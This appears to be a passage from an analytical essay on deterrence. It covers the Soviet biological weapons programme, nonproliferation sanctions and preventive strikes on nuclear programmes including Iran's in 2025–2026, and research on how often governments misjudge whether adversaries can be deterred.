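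Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book, and wrote that it "may have led to" a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, since the messages might have made the anthrax programme larger without causing Moscow to violate the treaty.

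The evidence is too weak to settle whether the deception influenced the Soviet decision to expand the programme. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and scientists. The Central Committee papers he has seen never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The deception may have had some influence, because the Central Committee approved the expansion within months of the last false messages.

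The programme also had supporters in Moscow who stood to gain from it. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind as a result. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas accepts that the remark may be apocryphal. Pasechnik said friends had told him that Ovchinnikov also wrote a memorandum urging the leadership to develop biological weapons with the new techniques, but Pasechnik had never read it.

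Ovchinnikov's main military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme. Some officers thought nuclear weapons had made Smirnov's work pointless, and a claim that the Americans were secretly ahead would have helped him answer them. Former colleagues agree that Ovchinnikov was very influential, so the institutional explanation has better support than most. Soviet officers later described similar pressure from missile manufacturers.

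Another reason for the decision, according to Zilinskas, was that the programme could very likely be kept secret. The secrecy was extreme even by Soviet standards. The former officers who talked openly about nuclear war in the early 1990s did not mention biological weapons in the two published volumes of that research, and most of them probably knew nothing about the programme.

Secret weapons cannot deter anyone, so the secrecy of the Soviet programme suggests that planners wanted the weapons for a surprise attack in a major war, or had never worked out a clear purpose. Former scientists guessed that the targets would have been China or the survivors of a nuclear exchange with the United States. The second guess is hard to reconcile with the lack of any way to deliver the germs to most of America.

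### Deterring use and deterring development

The condition for restraint helps explain how the same government could be easy to deter from using biological weapons but hard to deter from building them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success in either act was worth 10 to Soviet leaders, punishment for building the weapons was worth −20, and nuclear retaliation for using them was worth −190. Restraint was worth 4 if the leaders felt secure, but −10 if they thought the Americans were secretly building biological weapons while the Soviet Union held back.

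| Soviet choice | R | C | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the weapons, believing the Americans have stopped | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Build the weapons, believing the Americans are cheating | −10 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Use the weapons in a war | 4 | 190 | 0.03 |

If the West had a one-in-three chance of discovering the programme, and a one-in-four chance of punishing it if it did, the overall chance of punishment, p, would be about 8 per cent. Soviet leaders would then build the weapons whatever they believed about the Americans, but they would not use them if they saw even a 4 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation.

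The real chance of punishment may have been lower. The United States protested after Sverdlovsk and again in 1984, but never filed a formal complaint with the Security Council. After Pasechnik's defection, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count. They did so quietly while negotiating with Gorbachev over Germany and arms control, and attached no serious penalty to his refusals.

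The Western error of the 1970s was a miss, because governments believed the Soviet Union was showing restraint when it was not. By 1984 Washington had corrected the basic mistake but still did not know how large the programme was. The episode does not show that Soviet leaders could not be deterred, because nobody seriously threatened them over building the weapons. A threat might have had some effect, since Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed Western credits and technology, which the West could have threatened to withhold. He also said that the military programmes would continue, so he might have tried to keep both the programmes and the Western support.

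Inspections might have made discovery of the programme more likely and shown Soviet leaders that the Americans had really stopped. But inspectors would have had trouble telling a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, a difficulty that also affects proposals to monitor AI projects. The failed talks of the 1990s show that a determined government can use reciprocal visits to obstruct an inquiry.

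There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union ever used these weapons in war. This is consistent with Nixon's confidence in nuclear deterrence but only weakly supports it, because the programme was meant for a major war that never came. If Soviet leaders had planned to spread disease after a nuclear exchange, the United States would have had little left to threaten them with. The nuclear threat was most reliable in peacetime, when Soviet leaders had the least reason to use the weapons.

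### Russia's compliance today

Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and officially maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Three military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders. In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Russia might have kept parts of an offensive programme, but also that the situation might be better than people feared.

The American government has become more definite in its assessments of Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports a State Department finding that Russia had failed to comply with the biological weapons treaty. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, published in April 2025, repeats the assessment that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and in 2022 it accused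 the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine, which Washington denied.

The State Department does not publish most of the intelligence behind its finding, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust it. American officials were right about the Soviet programme in 1984 but wrong about Iraq's in 2002. Russia's history of deception is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not prove the finding, since Iraq also had a history of deception.

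## Deterring states from building nuclear weapons

Western governments never seriously threatened the Soviet Union over its germ laboratories, but they have tried much harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States has threatened friends and enemies with the loss of aid, trade and protection, and a few governments have bombed nuclear sites. Sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the states known to have tried to build nuclear weapons. By the political scientist Nicholas Miller's count, American sanctions stopped a weapons programme that had already started in three cases out of 22.

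### Programmes that never started

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this count leaves out most of the successes. A leader who expects sanctions and cannot withstand them never starts a programme, so the United States never has to impose any. Leaders who start one anyway have usually decided that they can withstand sanctions, so imposing them does little to change their minds.

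Miller tested this with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, his own list of American sanctions episodes, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. He expected threats to work on states that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection, but only if those states believed them. The threats became more believable in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring sanctions on states that took certain steps towards a bomb. He finds that since then only inward-looking regimes with few ties to the United States have pursued nuclear weapons. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, states began nearly a dozen programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple afterwards.

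How often threats work therefore depends on how many of the states that never started a weapons programme would have started one without the threats. In an invented example, 30 states could build a bomb, six start, and sanctions stop one of the six, for a visible success rate of 17 per cent. If fear of sanctions also held back four of the other 24, threats stopped five of the ten states that wanted a bomb. If it held back 14, threats stopped 15 of 20. Nobody can directly observe how many states were held back, so Miller has to infer it from which states started and when.

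In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), four scholars review the book in which Miller extended this work. Julia Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology began restricting sales during the same period, in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of American threats hard to isolate. Matthew Fuhrmann raises another possible influence, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promised not to build nuclear weapons, but he notes that Miller's result changes little when the statistics account for treaty membership. Both still find the main argument convincing, as does Andrew Coe, but Coe disputes Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. He argues that rewards raise the value of restraint just as sanctions lower the value of building weapons, so rewards should work if they are generous enough and depend on the state's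 conduct.

### Taiwan gives way twice

Threats can also stop a programme that has already begun, if the state depends on the United States and did not expect sanctions. Miller gives Taiwan as an example in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*.

Taiwan's government began working towards a bomb after China's first test in 1964, long before Congress passed its sanctions laws. It bought a research reactor from Canada of the same type that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. In 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was preparing to extract plutonium from used fuel. Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised that it would not. The following year the Carter administration demanded an end to the related research and warned that nuclear cooperation was at stake, and Taiwan gave in. Taiwan imported most of its energy and was building American-designed power stations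 that needed American fuel. It also relied on the United States for weapons and for protection from China.

In 1979 the United States moved its diplomatic recognition to Beijing and announced the end of its defence treaty with Taiwan. During the 1980s Taiwanese scientists secretly resumed some of their work on nuclear weapons. Washington found out because Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was reporting to the CIA. In January 1988 the agency brought him to the United States, and American officials then made Taiwan shut down the institute's reactor.

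Few governments have been as easy to threaten as Taiwan's. It wanted nuclear weapons for protection from China, but building them would have endangered the protection it already had from the United States. Even so, Taiwan became less restrained when American support weakened, and the second American threat depended on a well-placed spy.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in January 1972, a month after India defeated Pakistan and helped half the country secede. American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 did not stop it. Washington cut aid again in 1979 over a secret uranium enrichment plant, but that December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. By 1981 it was offering Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. Coe thinks American inducements failed because Pakistan expected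 to receive them whether it stopped or not. For most of the 1980s, American threats failed for the same reason, since Pakistan expected the same treatment either way. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, but by then Pakistan already had the means to make a bomb. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998.

North Korea had much less to lose from American sanctions, since it traded mainly with the Soviet Union and China. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but in 1992 international inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In 1994 Bill Clinton's government considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders estimated that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. Clinton instead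 made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and a promise of better relations.

The freeze held for eight years, although the United States fell far behind on the reactors and North Korea secretly bought enrichment equipment from Pakistan. In 2002 George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", his officials accused it of enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Sanctions have continued since.

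It is hard to say whether anything would have stopped North Korea. The plutonium freeze suggests that an offer could at least slow it down, but the secret purchases suggest that its leaders never intended to rely on American promises. Libya's experience later gave them more reason to doubt such promises. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

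### When governments attack nuclear programmes

A government that expects sanctions to fail may consider force. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The attacks include Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War and the bombing of reactors by both sides in the Iran–Iraq war. The plans that were never carried out include Kennedy's for China and Clinton's for North Korea. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks were part of a war already under way.

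States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had recently fought the other state, if the other state was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers, though North Korea in 1994 looks like an exception. Other researchers reran the calculation from the original data and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The direction of that effect is fairly clear, but its size is very uncertain, as expected with so few attacks.

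All three predictors concern how dangerous the other state seemed. An autocratic enemy with a history of fighting may still be deterrable, as the Soviet Union and China were, so states could often have been wrong to judge that such an enemy could not be deterred.

Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) began with the question of why Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 but left Iran's nuclear sites alone, according to Georgia Tech, her university. She argues that a leader's beliefs about nuclear proliferation, and about whether a particular adversary could be deterred once it had the bomb, explain such choices better than institutions do. Her cases cover American presidents from Kennedy to George W. Bush and several Israeli prime ministers.

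Whitlark uses evidence from before a leader took office so that she doesn't infer his beliefs from the decisions she is trying to explain. For Kennedy this includes his student thesis on Britain's failure to prepare for Hitler, published as *Why England Slept*. She concludes that he worried about proliferation in general and doubted that the United States could restrain a nuclear China, so he was likely to consider an attack. He did consider one, while Lyndon Johnson let the Chinese test go ahead. But Johnson also had two finished studies that Kennedy lacked, one of how China would behave and one of how little an attack would achieve. Beliefs explain Kennedy's interest in attacking better than they explain why neither president attacked.

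### Cost, power and visibility

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), model the choice between attacking and waiting. One state may secretly be building a weapon that would shift the balance of power. Its rival receives imperfect information about this and decides whether to strike first. In a simplified form, the rival attacks when

b × S > W,

where b is the probability that the other state is building the weapon, S is the harm that the shift in power would do to the rival, and W is the cost of a preventive war.

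Attacking a suspected nuclear programme is worthwhile for a rival when the probability that the programme exists (b), multiplied by the harm the weapon would do to the rival (S), exceeds the harm the rival would suffer in a war (W). If S is 100 and W is 30, an attack is worthwhile once b exceeds 0.3. If W is greater than S, the threat to attack is not credible, and a state that wants the weapon can build it openly. If S is greater than W and the rival can see everything, the state knows that a programme would bring certain attack, so it does not start one, and the threat succeeds without a war. If the rival's view is poor, some states will gamble on secrecy, as Taiwan did in the 1980s, and rivals will sometimes attack a state that is building nothing, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

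Poor visibility weakens deterrence by making a state that cheats less likely to be punished and an innocent state more likely to be. The risk of being punished anyway lowers the value of restraint. Inspections can help with both problems. If a strike would only delay the programme, S should include only the harm that the strike prevents. If it would prevent a fifth of the harm in this example, S falls to 20, and striking is not worthwhile even when b is 1.

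### Would Iran's leaders welcome martyrdom?

Israel and the United States have argued about Iran in these terms for two decades. The most extreme claim is that its rulers would accept their country's destruction for religious reasons. In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that some of them, including President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, believed the end of the world was near. He argued that mutual destruction would be an inducement to people who thought this way. He said Iran might choose 22 August, a significant date in the Islamic calendar, for a catastrophic act. In 2009 Benjamin Netanyahu warned against letting a "messianic apocalyptic cult" control atomic bombs.

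People who hold this view point to the war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iran sent teenage volunteers across minefields and praised the dead as martyrs. But commanders who send others to die may still want to live. In 1988 the supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire because his advisers had told him that Iran could not win, though he compared accepting it to drinking poison. Profiling Ahmadinejad was also a mistake, because the supreme leader, not the president, controlled the nuclear programme. The date Lewis mentioned passed without incident, though Iran had no bomb then.

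Several of the people responsible for fighting Iran disagreed with Netanyahu. In February 2012 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the regime "a rational actor". In March Meir Dagan, the recently retired head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said much the same. In April the head of the Israeli army, Benny Gantz, said he thought Iran's leaders were "very rational people". None of them wanted Iran to have the bomb, and Dagan had spent years sabotaging its nuclear programme.

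Iran's conduct supports the view that states can be deterred from building nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. They also judged that Iran weighed costs and benefits. After 2012 much of the world joined sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, and in 2015 Iran agreed to inspections and strict limits on enrichment. Miller counts this as a case where sanctions worked, at least for a time, because they were harsher than Iran had expected.

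The United States left that agreement in 2018. Miller (2019) argued that sanctions would keep their value only if relief came quickly and made a real difference, and that Washington should put the nuclear dispute ahead of its other complaints. The United States had instead reimposed sanctions while Iran was complying. From 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of it, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

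### The attack of June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Three months later Israel said it had evidence of recent work on one. Either could have been right, because Iran kept what it needed to build a weapon within reach. Iran could call this restraint because it had not built one, while Israel could call it preparation.

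Israel attacked on 13 June, and American bombers joined on 22 June. Whitlark's theory fits Netanyahu's long desire for such an attack but does not explain the timing, because he had held the same beliefs for decades. In about 2010 and 2011 his security chiefs, including Dagan, had opposed an attack. W fell to its lowest level yet in 2024, when Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Meanwhile, Iran's growing stock of uranium made S seem closer.

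Iran responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at a base in Qatar, but it gave warning first, and a ceasefire followed the next day. This caution suggests that the regime was not eager for martyrdom.

The twelve days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, with the possible exception of a new one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

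### War in 2026

Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites after the ceasefire. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by early 2026 Washington was saying Iran had begun to rebuild its programme, while Iran said it had not enriched uranium since June. Both claims were hard to check. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him.

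The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April and met for talks in Pakistan, according to a timeline in Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). They signed a preliminary agreement in June. The United States struck Iran again on 8 July in response to attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran retaliated. The June agreement had halted large-scale fighting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*, but the nuclear dispute and sanctions relief remain unresolved.

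By November 2026 inspectors still could not account for Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. Reuters quotes the IAEA as saying it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran also said it was committed to resuming inspections when conditions allowed. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel, in September 2026.

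### Did bombing make Iran want the bomb more?

Iranian leaders had long cited a religious ruling by Ali Khamenei that forbade nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint and oversee the supreme leader, said that reviewing Iran's military doctrine and its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an "unavoidable necessity". They cited repeated threats against the country, according to *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (Naharnet, 2026). The week before, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the National Security Council, had said that nobody had decided to change the doctrine. A senior general then said that religious rulings on nuclear weapons could change, according to *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026). *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) describes Iranian talk of enriching uranium to 90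 per cent, which is weapons grade.

Some of this talk may be bargaining, since a government that wanted the United States to stop threatening it would have good reason to talk like this. If it had secretly decided to build a bomb, it would have good reason to keep quiet. Iran came close to a bomb before anyone attacked it, so the strikes cannot have created its interest in one.

The attacks on Iran have probably strengthened its motive for building a bomb. In the first section's example, an actor that saw a probability q of being punished even if it refrained held back only if it put the probability of punishment for acting above 0.2 + 0.8q. If Iran's leaders think there is a three-in-four chance of another attack whatever they do, they would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that building a bomb would bring one before they were deterred. They have also seen the United States negotiate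 with nuclear-armed North Korea but kill the leader of Iran, which has no bomb.

The case for the strikes rests on denial. Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, and it has not tested a weapon. If its leaders expect Israel and the United States to find and destroy anything they rebuild, they may decide that trying is a waste of money. Syria did not build another reactor after Israel destroyed one in 2007, although civil war soon gave its government other concerns. But denial depends on finding the sites, and Israel and the United States now know less about Iran's uranium than they did on 12 June 2025. The strikes have made b in the inequality harder to estimate, so the two countries may bomb an idle site or overlook a working one. Inspectors could reduce both dangers, but Iran refuses to readmit them under threat, and their absence gives Israel and the United States a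 reason to keep threatening it.

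## How often the judgement is wrong

No dataset compares governments' judgements about whether adversaries could be deterred with what those adversaries then did, so nobody can calculate how often the judgements are wrong. Researchers have instead counted how often threats worked in past crises and tested how well officials judge uncertain questions about the world.

Even deciding whether a threat worked can be difficult, because analysts may disagree about which act it was meant to deter. *Dancing in the Dark* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2023) gives the example of NATO and Russia in 2022. One analyst could call the invasion of Ukraine a failure of NATO's deterrence, because Russia used force to settle a territorial dispute. Another could call it a success, because Russia did not attack a NATO member. A third could leave the case out, because NATO had never promised to defend Ukraine.

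### Counting the threats that worked

In the 1980s the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected crises in which one state threatened to attack another and a third state threatened to defend the victim. *What Makes Deterrence Work* (Huth and Russett, 1984) covers 54 cases from 1900 to 1980, and *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) covers a revised list of 58. The defender's threat counted as a success if the attacker neither used force on a significant scale nor won substantial concessions by threatening it. By this rule, the defender's threat worked in 34 of the 58 cases, or 59 per cent.

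Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reached a very different result from the same material. According to Fearon, they examined 67 cases from the two lists, accepted only ten as real attempts at deterrence, and found at most two successes. Even these two are doubtful. Egypt deterred Israel from attacking Syria in May 1967, but Israel attacked Syria the next month. The United States persuaded Turkey not to invade Cyprus in 1964, but Fearon notes that it did so by threatening to cut off aid, not to fight.

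The two teams agreed on what deterrence means but disagreed about how to tell whether a state had intended to attack. Huth and Russett relied on public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted documents or historical research showing that the attacker was serious, and they dropped most of the cases because they found no such evidence. For example, Huth and Russett counted Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 as a threat of force because British intelligence had reported Soviet troop movements, while Lebow and Stein cited historians who thought the pressure was purely diplomatic.

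The teams also differed over which act the defender was trying to prevent. Huth and Russett counted the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success for American deterrence, though Alexander George and Richard Smoke had earlier counted it as a failure. The Americans did not prevent the blockade, but the Soviet Union did not go on to attack the Western garrisons.

Both methods probably distort the count. Huth and Russett's rule can count a bluff as a success, because a state that never meant to attack will seem to have backed down. Lebow and Stein's rule probably leaves out real successes. An attack proves that the attacker was serious, but a state that drops its plan to attack may leave no record of the plan. In *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), Huth and Russett objected that a test of what makes deterrence work should not be limited to cases with serious attackers.

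Fearon explains the gap much as Miller explained the poor record of nuclear sanctions, by arguing that states that expect strong resistance usually don't start a crisis. A state that starts one anyway probably wants the prize enough to fight for it, so a further threat is unlikely to stop it. A state that expects little resistance may start a crisis in the hope of an easy gain and back down when someone unexpectedly threatens to fight. So in a list of crises, the most believable threats will often be the ones that failed, even if believable threats prevented many other crises from starting. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because states choose whether to start the crises that end up in the list. Lebow and Stein kept the cases with the most believable threats, so Fearon would expect them to find few successes.

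He compares two German decisions. In a dispute that ended in 1903, Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts, expecting the United States to stay out. When American warships gathered in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia about as likely to fight as not, but supported Austria against Serbia anyway. Russia's mobilisation was a more believable threat than Theodore Roosevelt's fleet had been, but it did not stop the war, because Germany had already accepted the risk.

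A government should therefore not treat either 59 or 20 per cent as the chance that its next threat will work. Both figures leave out every state that was too wary to start a crisis. They also don't measure how often governments misjudge whether an adversary can be deterred, because an adversary that was not deterred may still have been deterrable.

Later researchers changed the method and got different results again. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a new list of cases from 1895 to 1985 and treats compromise as an outcome halfway between success and failure. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, found that a defender's alliance with the threatened state affects what both sides do, whereas Huth and Russett's first study had found no systematic link between alliances and success.

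### RAND on the aggressor's motives

RAND's *What Deters and Why* (2019) combined a statistical analysis of American attempts to protect other countries since 1945 with case studies of Berlin, Iraq in 1990, NATO's northern flank in the Cold War and Russia's attack on Georgia. The researchers looked at twelve factors. SMA's *What Deters and Why* (2018), a summary of a talk by the RAND study's first author, Michael Mazarr, groups these factors under three questions: how motivated the aggressor is, whether the defender has made clear what it wants to prevent and how it would respond, and whether the aggressor finds the threat believable and intimidating.

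The aggressor's motivation mattered most. An early summary of the study, the World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018), calls this motivation "in some ways decisive". Weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter, while intensely motivated ones can be impossible. Large attacks seem to come more often from desperation about growing threats than from opportunism. The study therefore recommends combining clear threats with concessions that ease an aggressor's fears. RAND found that, in the condition for restraint, a low R is a more common cause of large wars than a high G.

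If RAND is right, the judgement of whether an adversary can be deterred depends mainly on its motivation, which is hard to observe before an attack and is easily exaggerated afterwards.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested the judgement of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. They were students at four institutions, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College, and in most classes more than 90 per cent of students took part. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, giving 63,130 estimates in all. Most statements concerned existing facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would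 declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were far too confident.

| What officials said | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent likely | 57 per cent |
| 10 per cent likely | 32 per cent |
| "Almost certain" | 68 per cent |
| "Remote chance" | 12 per cent |

When they said that a statement was certainly true or certainly false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their answers about existing facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

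Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, where lower is better. It squares the gap between an estimate and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Giving 90 per cent to a false statement scores 0.81, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. The officials could usually tell which statements were more likely to be true, but they lost the benefit by being too sure, and 96 per cent would have improved their scores by making every estimate less certain.

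They also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement put to them was true. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 questions they added up to 110 per cent on average, and the total was more than 100 per cent for 244 of them. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives.

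Officials may be too ready to say yes to whichever question they ask, so asking "Is this leader undeterrable?" can lead to a false alarm, while asking "Is this enemy deterred?" can lead them to miss a threat. Friedman advises comparing several explanations at once. In 2002, American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, when they could have weighed that possibility against rockets and other uses from the start.

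A small amount of training helped. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they made more cautious estimates. Even so, the average trained official did worse than they would have done by answering 50 per cent to every question. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the improvement would last.

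Friedman did not test judgements about whether threats would restrain an adversary. Officials answered his questions quickly and with little at stake, so the results reflect their first impressions, not the work of an intelligence agency. Studies of written intelligence forecasts are less discouraging. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian forecasts about the Middle East and nearby regions, in which analysts were not confident enough. He also cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates, in which analysts were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

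Judgements about deterrence may still be worse than the ones Friedman tested. He thinks officials are overconfident partly because nobody tells them how accurate they have been. An official who says that no threat would have stopped a foreign leader may never find out whether he was right, whereas he would know by January if he had correctly predicted a ceasefire by December.

### The historical cases compared

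The table lists some well-known judgements about whether threats would restrain an adversary or whether it was already holding back. The last column gives the confidence that the fourth column's label is correct.

| Case | Verdict at the time | Later evidence | Type of error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1938 | Chamberlain thought Hitler would keep his word | Germany invaded Czechoslovakia six months later | Miss | High |
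| Japan, 1941 | Hornbeck and Acheson thought war unlikely | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor | Miss | High |
| Soviet Union, 1950 | Some officials wanted to attack before it could | Records suggest Stalin was wary of fighting the United States | False alarm | Moderate |
| China, 1963 | Kennedy doubted that a nuclear China would be restrained | No nuclear use in 62 years | False alarm | Moderate |
| Egypt, 1973 | Israeli intelligence thought Egypt too weak in the air to attack | Egypt attacked for limited aims | Miss | High |
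| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s | Western governments mostly assumed restraint | Defectors, documents and Yeltsin's admission | Miss | High |
| Soviet Union, 1976 | Team B thought Moscow believed it could win a nuclear war | Former officers said its leaders did not believe this | Partial false alarm | Moderate |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 2003 | Bush said pressure had not restrained Saddam | He had stopped making the weapons, largely to escape sanctions | False alarm | High |
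| Iraq with a future nuclear bomb | Pollack doubted that threats would restrain Saddam | Saddam never had a bomb | Unknown | None possible |
| Iran, 2006 onwards | Lewis thought some of its rulers might welcome destruction | Iran accepted limits in 2015 and gave warning of its missile attack in 2025 | Probable false alarm | Moderate |
| North Korea, 2017 | McMaster doubted that ordinary deterrence applied | No nuclear use by late 2026 | Probable false alarm | Low |
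| Russia, 2022 | French and German officials doubted it would invade | Russia invaded Ukraine | Miss | High |
| Hamas, 2023 | The Israeli army thought it was deterred | Hamas attacked on 7 October | Miss | High |

There are six misses and six full, partial or probable false alarms. The even split doesn't show which error is more common, because these cases are famous ones rather than a random sample. Historians and official inquiries study disasters and bitter disputes. When a government rightly trusts its threats and nothing happens, few people write about it.

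Nobody knows how many such verdicts there have been, either, and the error rate depends on that total. Twelve errors would be 10 per cent of 120 verdicts but 0.5 per cent of 2,400. It is also unclear what counts as one verdict. The Israeli army's belief that Hamas was deterred could count once for the whole period after May 2021, or once for every report that repeated it.

Misses are also easier to confirm than false alarms, as the confidence column shows. All six misses are certain or nearly so, because an attack eventually happened or a secret weapons programme was discovered. The only false alarm as well established is one in which inspectors could investigate the suspected weapons programmes after an invasion. The evidence for the others is largely what the adversary did not do. Governments may therefore learn more from misses than from false alarms. They hold inquiries after surprise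 attacks, but may never hold one into a false alarm that led to an unnecessary concession or arms programme.

HCSS's *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021) observes that policy discussions commonly equate the absence of war with successful deterrence. Sweijs and Bertolini want analysts to show first that the adversary had the motive, means and opportunity to attack, and that it held back after the threat. Analysts should then give plausible reasons to think it would otherwise have attacked. Many claimed successes would probably fail this test.

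A government that launches preventive attacks on every adversary it considers undeterrable will never see whether deterrence would have worked.

### Why most alarms may be false

If undeterrable adversaries are rare, even fairly good assessors will usually be wrong when they judge an adversary undeterrable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of adversaries are undeterrable, and that assessors correctly identify 80 per cent of these but also misjudge 20 per cent of deterrable adversaries as undeterrable. About 83 per cent of their "undeterrable" verdicts would then be wrong.

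Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 adversaries are undeterrable. Assessors recognise 40 of them, but also wrongly call 190 of the other 950 undeterrable. They have then judged 230 adversaries undeterrable and been right about 40, or about 17 per cent. The false alarms outnumber the correct judgements because far more adversaries are deterrable than undeterrable.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure, known as the base rate. With equally skilled assessors, it changes as follows.

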